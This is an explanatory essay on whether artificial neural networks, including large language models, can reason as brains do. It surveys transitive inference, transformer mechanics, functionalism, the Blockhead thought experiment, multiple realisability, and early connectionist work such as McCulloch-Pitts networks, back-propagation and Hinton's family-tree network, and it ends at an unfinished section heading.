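# Can reasoning arise in an artificial neural network as it does in a brain?

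## The question and the concepts it depends on

An artificial neural network is a mathematical system of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It acquires its abilities through training on examples, and its design loosely follows the networks of nerve cells in brains. The best-known networks today are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that leading models match or exceed human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. The models may be reasoning when they do this, or they may be doing something else that has the same results. Philosophers and cognitive scientists were already arguing about this question in the 1980s, over much smaller networks.

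One short argument for answering yes is that brains are networks of neurons, and brains reason. So a network can reason, and it is hard to see why it would have to be made of living cells. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in June 2025 at a University of Toronto event, which Kalvapalle (2025) covered for the university's news service. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, Sutskever called the brain a biological computer and asked, "So why can't the digital computer, a digital brain, do the same things?"

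The argument shows that some networks reason, but an artificial network differs from a brain in its material, structure and history. The conclusion follows only if none of those differences matters to reasoning.

Critics have three main replies. Classicists, who hold that thinking consists of operating on sentence-like symbols according to rules, reply that ordinary networks lack symbols with parts, and that a network which had them would merely be a classical symbol-processing machine made of a different material. Other philosophers argue that reasoning requires a thinker who grasps that some considerations support a conclusion, and that computation alone does not supply this grasp. Sceptics about language models argue that these systems retrieve and recombine material from their training text. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025), for instance, the computer scientist Højer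 attributes their seemingly reasoned output to statistical regularities in the data.

### Mary, John and Michael

A small example helps compare these positions. Someone learns that Mary is braver than John and that John is braver than Michael, and concludes that Mary is braver than Michael. The conclusion is new, since neither premise mentions Mary and Michael together, and it must be true if the premises are. Psychologists call this transitive inference.

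Researchers have tested transitive inference in many species. Allen (2006) describes the standard laboratory version, in which experimenters train an animal on neighbouring pairs of five stimuli, A to E, rewarding the choice of A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Then they present B and D together for the first time. B and D make a fair test because each was rewarded in one training pair and unrewarded in another, whereas A was always rewarded and E never was. Pigeons, rats, chimpanzees, squirrel monkeys and four-year-old children have all shown transitive inference. Yet *Reinforcement accounts for transitive inference performance* showed that a simple model of associative learning, which only strengthens or weakens associations after each trial, can account for transitive choices under every condition in the literature at the time.

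Association may still be the wrong explanation of what the animals do. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues first gave rhesus macaques and human participants a block of trials with only F and G, in which they were repeatedly rewarded for choosing F, and then taught them a list from A to G. A learner that only tallied rewards should have overrated F and had trouble with the rest of the list, but the early rewards did not have this effect.

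Different processes can produce the same correct choice, and telling them apart takes an experiment designed for that purpose. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is success or failure on a given test. Millière and Buckner treat performance as evidence of competence, but evidence that further facts can overturn. A language model might answer "Mary" because its training text happens to contain many brave Marys. A person who fully understands the problem might still say "Michael" when tired. In *Inferential Transitions*, the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum compare such slips with Broca's aphasia, in which brain damage can stop people from producing sentences even though they still know the language.

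### How the networks work

The unit of an artificial network, also called a neuron, performs one small calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carries it, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is an adjustable constant and f is the activation function. A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −0.4, and b at zero, the sum is −0.3 and the unit outputs 0. If the second weight is −0.1 instead, the unit outputs 0.3. Without the change in slope at zero, a deep network could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

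Units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The network's wiring and weights determine what it computes, and training sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. An optimisation algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Over millions or billions of examples, these shifts produce a network that performs the task well, although nobody has written a procedure for doing so.

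A biological neuron only roughly resembles a unit in an artificial neural network. Both combine many inputs, and some of a neuron's inputs excite it while others inhibit it. But the neuron sends brief electrical pulses whose timing can matter, while the artificial unit outputs a single number. Neurons are also connected in dense feedback loops, which a simple layered network lacks.

Most language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. At first the vector is the same wherever the token occurs. Then, layer by layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from the surrounding text. It adds a sum of the form aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … to the vector for token i, where each v carries information from one token and each a reflects how relevant that token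 is to token i. The network computes the a's afresh for every text, whereas its w's stay fixed once training ends. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it". In the Mary example, attention can connect the two mentions of John, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular network uses it that way.

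A network may draw its premises from its weights, where it stored them during training, or from its input text. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) compares these two sources, using transitive inference as its test case. In the test of premises stored in the weights, the order of the items stays fixed throughout training and the network sees only pairs such as A and B or B and C, so it must generalise to answer correctly about A and C.

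A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a text. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), and training raises the probability of the token that came next. To produce text, the system picks a likely token, appends it, and runs again on the longer sequence. This first stage of training often uses trillions of words and produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. Further training on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers turns it into a chatbot.

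A reasoning model goes through one more stage of training. According to Højer, developers first train the model on many worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model learns to write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Asked about Mary and Michael, it might write out the order of all three people and then name one. Each token it writes becomes input to the next step, so the model can do serial calculations too long for a single pass through its layers. Millière and Buckner cite results showing that this writing enlarges the class of problems a model can solve. Højer objects to the label "reasoning" because researchers now apply it to a format of output, while standard definitions of the word describe a logical process.

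### What counts as reasoning

Philosophers roughly agree that reasoning is a move from some representations, the premises, to another, the conclusion, in a way that depends on how the premises support the conclusion. They disagree about what else reasoning requires.

The most permissive accounts allow that minds without language can make inferences. Buckner has proposed a "lower bound" for inference, on which the representations can be mental maps or models rather than sentences, and the rules need not belong to logic. A thinker may judge a case by its similarity to others, using rules of thumb that suit its surroundings. The Brains Blog's *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) defends a similarly minimal conception of inferences as "rationally evaluable transitions", and includes speed and frugality among the things that can make a transition rational. In *The Study of Inference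 in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, Melis (2026) discusses a task in which an ape knows that an experimenter has put food in one of two cups, but not which one, and then sees that one cup is empty. Many apes go straight for the other cup. They may have reasoned "this one or that one; not this one; so that one", or they may have updated a mental picture of where the food is.

By this standard, a person is reasoning if they picture Mary, John and Michael on a line from bravest to least brave and use the positions of Mary and Michael to tell which of them is braver. A language model is also reasoning if it reaches the answer by applying a general procedure to its vectors rather than recalling a memorised answer.

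Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, offers a way to make that proviso more precise. Shea calls a step content-specific if it leads reliably from one truth to another only because of the particular contents it connects. Someone may go directly from the thought that Fido is a dog to the thought that Fido barks, without any premise about dogs in general. The step works because dogs bark, and it doesn't help with conclusions about parrots. Logical inference instead uses a general procedure, so someone who can apply it to "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man" can also apply it to "All meerkats are skittish, Oleg is a meerkat". Shea argues that people use concepts in both kinds of step, and that a basic network makes mostly content-specific ones, though a network can learn general ones too. In modern networks the difference is a matter of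 degree, according to Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*.

Shea offers this as a distinction between styles of computation, not as a definition of reasoning, but it separates the possible ways of handling the Mary example quite well. A network that has only learned to output "Mary" after those three names in that order has a content-specific disposition, which doesn't help it with Oleg, Priya and Tomasz. A network that can handle any three names has something more general, but it might still work only for bravery and fail with height. It might also be too general. If Ann is the mother of Beth and Beth is the mother of Carol, Ann is not the mother of Carol, but a procedure that treated every relation alike would conclude that she is.

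Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set a stricter standard, which they call a bare inferential transition. The starting and resulting states must both be representations with constituents. A sentence has constituents because it divides into words in only one correct way, whereas a picture has none because it can be cut anywhere and each piece still depicts something. The system must also have a rule built into its architecture. The starting state must fit the rule's "if" part, and the resulting state its "then" part, because of how their constituents are arranged. Finally, no outside factor may be responsible for the step. A rule counts as built in if the system would, barring breakdowns, always move from states of the one form to states of the other. A programmer need not have written the rule, so training could in principle install it.

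They do not require the thinker to be conscious of the step, and they cite an experiment in support. Participants read "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds, then p flashed for 50 milliseconds between masks, too briefly for them to be aware of it. This made q easier for them to process, but flashing q did not make p easier to process. Following the rule *modus ponens* (from "if p then q" and p, infer q) should produce the effect only from p to q, whereas merely associating the two statements should produce it in both directions.

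The Mary inference, as stated, fails this test. Its form is "x R y, y R z, so x R z", which is invalid because it fails when R is "is the mother of". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that the similar step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is an inference only if the thinker also uses the thought that red things are coloured, and is otherwise an association. The step about Mary would also need a further premise, that whenever x is braver than y and y is braver than z, x is braver than z. One might try to avoid needing this premise by counting "more than" as a logical word, like "if" and "not", since comparisons seem to behave this way whatever the adjective. The person who pictures a line from bravest to least brave would fail the test in either case, because a picture lacks constituents.

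The most demanding accounts treat reasoning as something a person does in forming or revising beliefs. The person must appreciate that the premises support the conclusion, a requirement that Paul Boghossian calls the taking condition. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, argues that this appreciation can be an epistemic feeling rather than a further belief about the premises. In the Mary example, these accounts require more than a valid rule leading from two states to a third. Someone must believe the premises, appreciate that they settle the matter between Mary and Michael, and draw the conclusion for that reason. Millière and Buckner point out that if language models have no beliefs, then on such an account they cannot reason, whatever their test scores. Two people could therefore agree on everything a network does, and on how it does it, and still disagree about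 whether it reasons.

### "The way it does in brains"

The comparison with brains is ambiguous. It can mean that a network reaches the conclusions its premises support in about as wide a range of cases as a brain does, that it reaches them by the same internal procedure, or that it acquired the ability through the same learning process.

Two systems can be alike in function, procedure or history without being alike in all three. Suppose a person answers the question about Mary by picturing a line, and a network answers it by applying a rule to sentence-like vectors. They share a function but use different procedures. If the network also placed the three people along a line in its vectors, the procedures would match, but the histories would still differ, because a language model adjusts its weights by error correction over orders of magnitude more words than any child encounters.

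Sutskever's question, whether a digital brain could "do the same things", is about function. Saying that it could is a weaker claim than saying that it would use the same procedures or learn in the same way. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, need not require a network to copy the brain's wiring or learning history. Claims about procedure need evidence of how the systems work internally, and Millière regards it as an open question whether the mechanisms in today's networks resemble those of human cognition. Buckner thinks deep learning makes it substantially more plausible that rational cognition can develop without innate theories or concepts, but also warns that enthusiasts sometimes have a simplistic view of how these systems' successes relate to the ways humans and animals solve problems.

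### Two senses of emergence

Researchers often say that reasoning "emerges" in networks, and they use the word in two senses. In the first, an ability emerges if training produces it although nobody programmed it in or trained for it specifically. Millière and Buckner give the example of models that learn only to predict text but can also translate or solve mathematical problems. Some critics object even to this modest usage because one can often trace the ability back to the data. For example, it is not very surprising that a model produces plausible chess moves after processing thousands of chess games.

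An ability may also be called emergent if it is missing from smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. How abrupt the change looks depends partly on the scoring method, which can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a problem has ten steps, an answer earns credit only if every step is right, and errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will solve about 11 per cent of such problems. At 90 per cent per step it will solve about 35 per cent, and at 98 per cent it will solve about 82 per cent.

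The argument from brains requires only that reasoning emerge without being programmed. Nobody programmed reasoning into brains either, and children acquire it gradually. If a network learned a general procedure for cases like Mary's through training alone, the smoothness of its progress would not affect the argument.

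## The functionalist case: reasoning is defined by what it does

Functionalists fill the gap in the argument from brains by saying what reasoning is. If a process counts as reasoning because of what it does within a system, then a network's material and history matter only so far as they affect what it does. In full, the argument runs:

1. What makes a process reasoning is its causal role: what sets it off, how its internal states affect one another, and what it leads to.
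2. Playing a causal role takes the right organisation, and no particular material.
3. An artificial neural network can have the organisation that reasoning takes.
4. Therefore, an artificial neural network can reason.

Critics reject different steps of this argument. Boghossian and others think a reasoner must appreciate why the premises support the conclusion, so they deny that a causal role is enough, at least if it leaves out this appreciation. John Searle challenges the same step with his Chinese room, a thought experiment about someone who follows rules for Chinese symbols without understanding them. The philosopher Rosa Cao accepts that roles define mental states but denies that they leave the choice of material open. Classicists usually don't object to the material, since their model of a thinker is a computer running a symbolic program, but they deny that an ordinary neural network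 has the right organisation.

Sceptics about language models can accept the whole argument. Its conclusion is only that some artificial network could reason, and they doubt that the current ones do.

### Putnam and Lewis on defining mental states

Hilary Putnam developed the first version of functionalism in the 1960s, inspired by the Turing machine, an idealised computer (McGrath and Russin, 2024, *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*). A table fully specifies what such a machine does by giving the output and next state for each combination of internal state and input. A ticket machine that charges two coins, for example, needs only two states. In the waiting state, a coin produces no ticket and moves the machine to the half-paid state. In the half-paid state, a coin produces a ticket and moves the machine back to waiting. The machine is in the half-paid state whenever it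 would respond to a coin this way, whether it keeps track with a lever or a circuit. Putnam proposed that mental states are states of this kind, defined by a far larger table that gives the probabilities of outputs and next states.

The main rival was the identity theory, which held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Putnam objected that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all feel pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were a single physical-chemical state, every creature capable of pain would have to be capable of that state. This is unlikely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, because distantly related species often evolve similar traits that differ in their physical make-up. Identity theorists had also presented their identities as laws of nature, so the theory would fail if it were even physically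 possible for a creature to feel pain without the brain state. And because they meant the theory to cover every mental state, a single state with two physical forms would refute it. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the possibility that the same role can be filled by different physical states.

Putnam's animals all have living nerve cells, however. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI for consciousness, warns that evidence that a role can be realised in several ways is not evidence that any material can realise it. A chair, for example, can be made of wood or steel but not of smoke. McGrath and Russin describe deep networks as the most plausible man-made realisations of sophisticated cognitive functions so far, but someone who doubts that networks reason won't count them as realisations of reasoning. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*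 (2025) uses "cognition thesis" for the view that cognition can emerge from many structurally distinct systems if they are arranged in the right way, and reports that researchers rely on this view when they study bees, octopuses and slime moulds. It has been a productive working assumption, but its success doesn't settle whether silicon can realise reasoning. To settle that, functionalists need to describe the role of reasoning in enough detail to show what it requires.

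David Lewis offered a method for writing such descriptions in the early 1970s. It begins with a theory that uses the mental terms one wants to define, such as this small one: "Hearing a trusted statement usually produces a belief. Beliefs that together settle a question can set off an inference. An inference produces a new belief, and beliefs guide answers." The next step is to replace "belief" with X and "inference" with Y. Hearing a trusted statement usually produces an X, Xs that together settle a question can set off a Y, and so on. Beliefs and inferences are then whatever things in the system stand in these relations. In general, if T is the theory, the method replaces its mental terms with variables and says that something fits the resulting pattern:

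∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ)

Each term names whatever occupies its place. The definition defines "belief" and "inference" together, but it is not circular, because the other words in it, such as "hearing" and "answers", already have a meaning. Science has to discover what occupies the places, which may be neural activity in a person and something else in another system. A theory that requires more of reasoning gives a stricter definition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could add that the states must have sentence-like constituents, and Boghossian's followers could add a clause about appreciating support, provided that appreciation has a causal role of its own.

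### The role in the Mary example

For the inference that Mary is braver than Michael, a fairly permissive description of the role would be:

- Inputs: the system takes in that x is braver than y and that y is braver than z, for any x, y and z, whether from speech, observation or memory.
- Internal transitions: the two resulting states together produce a third, which carries the information that x is braver than z. Neither would produce it alone. The third state can then act as a premise for further conclusions.
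- Outputs: when someone asks who is braver, the system names x. It also uses the conclusion elsewhere, for instance in choosing x over z for a dangerous job.
- Counterfactuals: if the system had learned that John is braver than Mary, it would have drawn no conclusion about Mary and Michael. If the relation had been "is the mother of", it would not have concluded that x is the mother of z. If it lost confidence in a premise, it would stop relying on the conclusion.

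One mechanism that could play this role eliminates possible orders. Three people can stand in six orders from bravest to least brave. "Mary is braver than John" eliminates three of them, and "John is braver than Michael" eliminates two more, which leaves Mary, John, Michael. The mechanism answers a question only if the answer is the same in all the remaining orders. If the premises state only that John is braver than both of the others, two orders remain. Mary is braver than Michael in one and less brave in the other, so the mechanism gives no answer about which of them is braver.

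A quite different mechanism stores sentences and applies a rule that derives "x is braver than z" from "x is braver than y" and "y is braver than z". If "John" comes at the end of one sentence and at the start of another, it writes the conclusion. If "John" comes at the start of both, the rule doesn't apply. Either mechanism could also handle height or age if it had a list of the relations that work this way.

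Both mechanisms play the role, but they would differ under a more detailed description. For ten people, the eliminating mechanism would start with 3,628,800 orders, whereas the rule would add at most 36 sentences to the nine needed to link everyone in a chain. The two would therefore need very different amounts of time and memory. A functionalist has to decide whether such differences belong to the role of reasoning.

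### Blockhead

Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment, now known as Blockhead, is a counterexample to defining reasoning by behaviour alone, without reference to internal transitions. Under that definition, a system reasons if it is disposed to give the answers that a reasoner would give. Blockhead is a machine that converses by looking up replies in a giant table, which its makers have filled with a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation up to some time limit.

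In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a version in which a machine uses spreadsheets to control a human body. The machine finds the current input in the first column of the open sheet, sends the output beside it in the second column, and opens the sheet whose number appears in the third. Because the open sheet changes, the machine can respond differently to the same input at different times, as a person might after learning something in between.

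Nobody could build Blockhead. If the other speaker could choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn, a table for 27 turns would need 10⁸¹ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But a definition of reasoning should apply correctly to imaginary cases too. When someone asks about Mary and Michael, Blockhead finds the stored reply "Mary", and with other names it finds another stored reply that is also correct. Its makers did all the reasoning when they filled in the table, and Block said the machine itself had the intelligence of a toaster.

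Most functionalists agree with Block that the machine lacks a mind, and think their theory explains why. The functional role includes transitions between internal states, and Blockhead has no state that carries "John is braver than Michael" and combines with other states to produce conclusions. Changing one cell of its table changes one reply in one conversation, whereas changing the sentence about John and Michael in the system that stores sentences changes the answer to every question that depends on it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) makes this kind of difference part of a definition, though of consciousness rather than reasoning. Under that definition, a system must match the original in how its internal organisation responds to interventions, so a lookup table with the same external behaviour fails.

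Pelczar defends Blockhead against David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who had argued that it lacks the right causal links between earlier and later states because almost everything about it is fixed in advance and only the active entry changes. Pelczar replies that its later responses do depend on its earlier states, which determine which sheet is open. It also shouldn't matter that someone wrote down all the possibilities beforehand, since a person would still have a mind even if a demon had recorded every possible state of their brain before they were born. Pelczar adds that natural selection favoured brains for the behaviour they produced, and their internal wiring only as a means to that behaviour, which suggests that cognition consists in the relation between inputs and outputs.

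Pelczar concedes that the evolutionary argument isn't conclusive, because cognition may have as much to do with how brains produce behaviour as with the behaviour itself. This seems especially plausible for reasoning, which is a move from premises to a conclusion. Blockhead reaches its answer about Mary without making that move.

If internal organisation is part of the role, correct answers alone cannot establish that a system reasons. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which resembles adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network memorised its training examples, scoring 100 per cent on them but poorly on new sums. After much more training, it answered new sums correctly too, using a general method that in effect places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. Its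 accuracy on the training examples was the same before and after this change in mechanism.

The network failed on new sums because it had memorised only some of the answers. A network that had memorised every answer would have passed, so researchers also need to look inside the network. One method is causal intervention, in which they change an internal state and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a language model given the words "I ate these". If researchers change its internal representation of "these" from plural to singular, and "apple" becomes a more likely next word than "apples", the model was using that representation.

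Some philosophers have inferred from multiple realisability that psychologists can ignore such internal details, since another realisation of the same mind would have different ones. McGrath and Russin reply with the example of chess. People can play it with plastic pieces or with coconuts in the sand, and the material makes no difference to what a pawn is. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game could learn a lot from seeing that the pieces in the front row are all the same size and shape.

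### Whether the role requires living tissue

Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological properties have different physical realisations in different creatures. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, objects that a function limits what can perform it, and that neuroscience has shown the brain's functions to be far more complicated than philosophers had assumed. If neurons only sent all-or-nothing pulses, a chip could replace one by sending the same pulses. But neurons also respond to substances such as nitric oxide that diffuse through the tissue. Other brain cells, called astrocytes, help regulate the connections between neurons. Neurons also change as they work, which affects how they respond later.

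A replacement would have to do all this at the right speed. It would also have to cope with the fact that metabolism and signalling evolved together. ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between them. A computer could in theory simulate the chemistry, but Cao points to the massive amount of computation needed to simulate a single interaction between proteins for less than a millisecond. A non-biological duplicate of the brain's full organisation may therefore be impossible under the actual laws of nature, even if it is easy to imagine. Block has more recently argued that biology contributes something non-functional to consciousness. As Pelczar notes, this differs from Cao's position, which makes biology necessary only for the functions it performs.

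Functionalists can reply that reasoning doesn't require a duplicate of the whole brain. The role in the Mary example includes no pulses, chemicals or reaction times, and an ordinary computer could run either of the two mechanisms that fill it. Cao leaves room for this reply by objecting mainly to the idea of reproducing the whole collection of functions that make up an organism's mental life. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific capacities under restricted conditions. Weiskopf (2020), in *functional kinds in the special sciences*, goes further and uses comparisons of early vision across species to argue that different physical mechanisms do converge on common functional properties.

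But functionalists can't choose whatever level of detail suits them. Cao recounts an objection by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who suspect that multiple realisability comes from describing minds loosely and brains closely. Human pain resembles octopus pain when described loosely, but at that level the two brains also have a good deal in common, and a closer description shows differences in both the pains and the brains. Cao also rejects the quick argument that problem solving must be multiply realisable because an answer is the same whether a machine speaks it or displays it. This shows only that the output can take several forms, not that the process can.

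A description of reasoning that is too coarse will count Blockhead as a reasoner, while one that is too detailed may rule out everything except human beings. A sensible compromise is to describe whatever explains why the system gets new cases right. In the Mary example, that means states that carry the premises and combine to produce the conclusion. This is enough to answer Cao on permissive accounts of reasoning, but it may not be on accounts that also require beliefs, because having beliefs could depend on much more of an organism's mental life.

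### The case for today's language models

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT already reasons, without relying on functionalism. They start from ordinary observations. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, for example, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. On their view, answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that can select actions to achieve goals and select answers to address questions, they argue, can reason. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) observes that most writers defend or deny one mental capacity at a time. But Cappelen and Dever defend nearly all of them together, leaving aside only consciousness.

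Cappelen and Dever's starting point depends on trusting people's ordinary judgements about what has a mind. They put the accuracy of these judgements well above 99 per cent, since people hardly ever take a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object. The early chatbot ELIZA, which produced canned replies, fooled people only briefly, if at all, whereas people have had far longer conversations with current models. They do not see Blockhead as a problem, because they treat behaviour as evidence of a mind and do not claim that it constitutes one. Similarly, if Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife, it is reasonable to conclude that Jones is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible.

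This is a good answer to the mere possibility of Blockhead, but the strength of the evidence depends on how likely a system is to behave this way without reasoning. A human stranger is extremely unlikely to do so. A language model learns from text in which people set out their reasoning, so it might reproduce the signs of reasoning without the process that usually produces them, just as a knife in Jones's hand would be weaker evidence on a film set. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions, which makes it hard to apply the 99 per cent figure for neighbours and refrigerators to chatbots.

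Language models are not literal Blockheads. Millière and Buckner point out that they can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text absent from their training data. They therefore cannot be using a complete table of replies, though they could still be combining partial memories with shallow rules. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, treats this as a question about which algorithm the models run, and argues that internal representations drive at least part of their behaviour.

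Goldstein and Levinstein also look inside the models, testing them against existing theories of mental representation. Together, these theories require internal states that carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and get their content from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions, with training as the process of selection. They leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. A small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Agents that plan, write and debug software over many steps behave much more as if they had beliefs and desires, but users set the agents' goals.

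According to Millière and Buckner, David Chalmers suggests that researchers can make progress while that question remains open by looking inside models for "generalized propositional attitudes". Propositional attitudes are states such as believing or wanting that something is so, and the generalized versions leave out the specifically human features of belief and desire. In the Mary example, a researcher might look for a state with the content "John is braver than Michael" that guides the model's answers, whether or not it amounts to a belief. If such states combined as the role describes, a functionalist with a permissive account could call the process reasoning. Boghossian could still object that nothing in the model takes the premises to support the conclusion.

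## The connectionist case: reasoning can be learned by adjusting connections

Functionalists describe the organisation that reasoning requires, but not how a network would acquire it. Connectionists think a network can learn it by adjusting its connections. This requires that some setting of the connections produces the right conclusions, and that training can find that setting.

### What a network can compute

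McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, showed that networks of very simple units can do logic. A neuron, as they described it, either fires or doesn't, just as a proposition is either true or false, so firing can stand for "true". In modern notation, a unit with inputs A and B fires if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ

where x₁ is 1 if A is firing and 0 if it isn't, x₂ does the same for B, and θ is the unit's threshold. Different weights and thresholds give different logical operations:

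| Operation | w₁ | w₂ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A and not B | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| not A | −1 | 0 | 0 |

McCulloch and Pitts's own units needed some excitation before they could fire, so a net with silent inputs stayed silent. To compute a plain "not", such a net needs an extra unit that is always active.

No single unit can compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. The unit must not fire when neither input does, so θ must be above zero. It must fire for A alone and for B alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs do, when it should not. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this kind famous in 1969.

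A second layer solves the problem. One unit computes "A and not B", another computes "B and not A", and a third fires if either of them does:

| A | B | A and not B | B and not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same method works for any logical function. A designer can give each combination of inputs that should produce "true" its own unit, and connect all these units to an "or" unit. McCulloch and Pitts also designed nets that respond to events over time. One reproduces an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot. Its "hot" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two steps ago, while its "cold" neuron fires only if the receptor stays active for two steps in a row. They added that a net with a tape it can read and write on can compute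 exactly what a Turing machine can.

So networks can compute any logical function, but the proof guarantees only that the outputs are right. A network with one unit for each combination of inputs is a lookup table, like Blockhead. With 20 inputs it could need about a million units, and nothing in it would combine premises. The proof also doesn't involve any training. McCulloch and Pitts knew that learning changes the nervous system, and they showed that a fixed net with loops could reproduce the behaviour of a net whose connections change. But they gave no procedure for a net to find the right connections. In their examples, a designer works them out from a logical description of the task.

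### The 1986 programme

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network that, as Millière recounts, could learn to classify patterns by adjusting its weights. But Rosenblatt's learning rule trained only one layer of weights, so it could not teach the network exclusive-or from A and B alone. Training a network with hidden layers, which lie between input and output, is harder because the trainer knows what the output units should do but not what the hidden units should do.

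David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution, back-propagation, in 1986. They replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the error. The method first runs the network forwards and compares each output with its target. Then it works backwards and calculates a signal δ for each unit, which measures how much the error would fall if the unit's weighted sum rose slightly. For a hidden unit j, this signal is

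δⱼ = f′(sⱼ) × (w₁ⱼδ₁ + w₂ⱼδ₂ + …)

where sⱼ is the unit's weighted sum, f′ is the slope of the activation function at that point, and each wₖⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j to a later unit k. Suppose a hidden unit connects to two output units with weights 2 and −1, and their signals are 0.1 and 0.3. The sum in brackets is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The hidden unit should therefore have been less active, and the method lowers the weights on whichever of its inputs were active.

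In the same year, Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published two volumes on what they called parallel distributed processing. "Parallel" meant that many units work at once, and "distributed" meant that a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in many patterns. Ten on-off units can represent only ten things if each thing has its own unit, but 1,024 if each has its own pattern. If the patterns for "robin" and "sparrow" share most of their active units, much of what a network learns about robins will also apply to sparrows without further training.

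The best-known example of rule-like behaviour in these volumes was Rumelhart and McClelland's model of the English past tense. They first trained a network on 10 common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network began to make mistakes such as "comed" on verbs it had previously got right, as children do. It behaved as if it had learned the rule "add -ed", though it had only a set of weights. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince later objected that the mistakes appeared because the researchers had suddenly added so many regular verbs, a change that children don't experience.

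### Hinton's family trees

Hinton's family-tree network is closer to reasoning. Hinton invented two families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. Each family had 12 members over three generations. Twelve relations, such as father, wife and aunt, connected the members, which gave 104 questions in all of the form "Who is Colin's aunt?"

The network received a person and a relation, and had to activate the output unit for each person who stood in that relation to the first. Its input layer had one unit for each of 24 people and 12 relations. The people units fed a group of 6 hidden units, and the relation units fed another group of 6. Both groups fed a layer of 12 units, which fed a layer of 6, which fed 24 output units, one per person. The network had 576 connections.

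Hinton trained the network with 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 questions, then tested it on the other four. Over two such runs, it answered seven of the eight held-out questions correctly. Guessing one person at random would succeed about once in 24 tries.

The hidden units show how it did this. The input represented each person as a separate unit, with no information about nationality or age. Yet one of the six hidden units for people came to distinguish the English family from the Italian one, another tracked generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. These features support inferences. For example, the father of someone in the middle generation must be in the oldest generation. Because most of the units did not encode nationality, what the network learned from one family helped with the other.

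This is good evidence that back-propagation can learn useful concepts that nobody supplied. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because there were only eight test questions and the network could not answer questions about a new family until someone gave it more units and more training. In Shea's terms, the network went beyond memorised answers, but its steps still depended on the contents it had learned.

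### Rules as approximations

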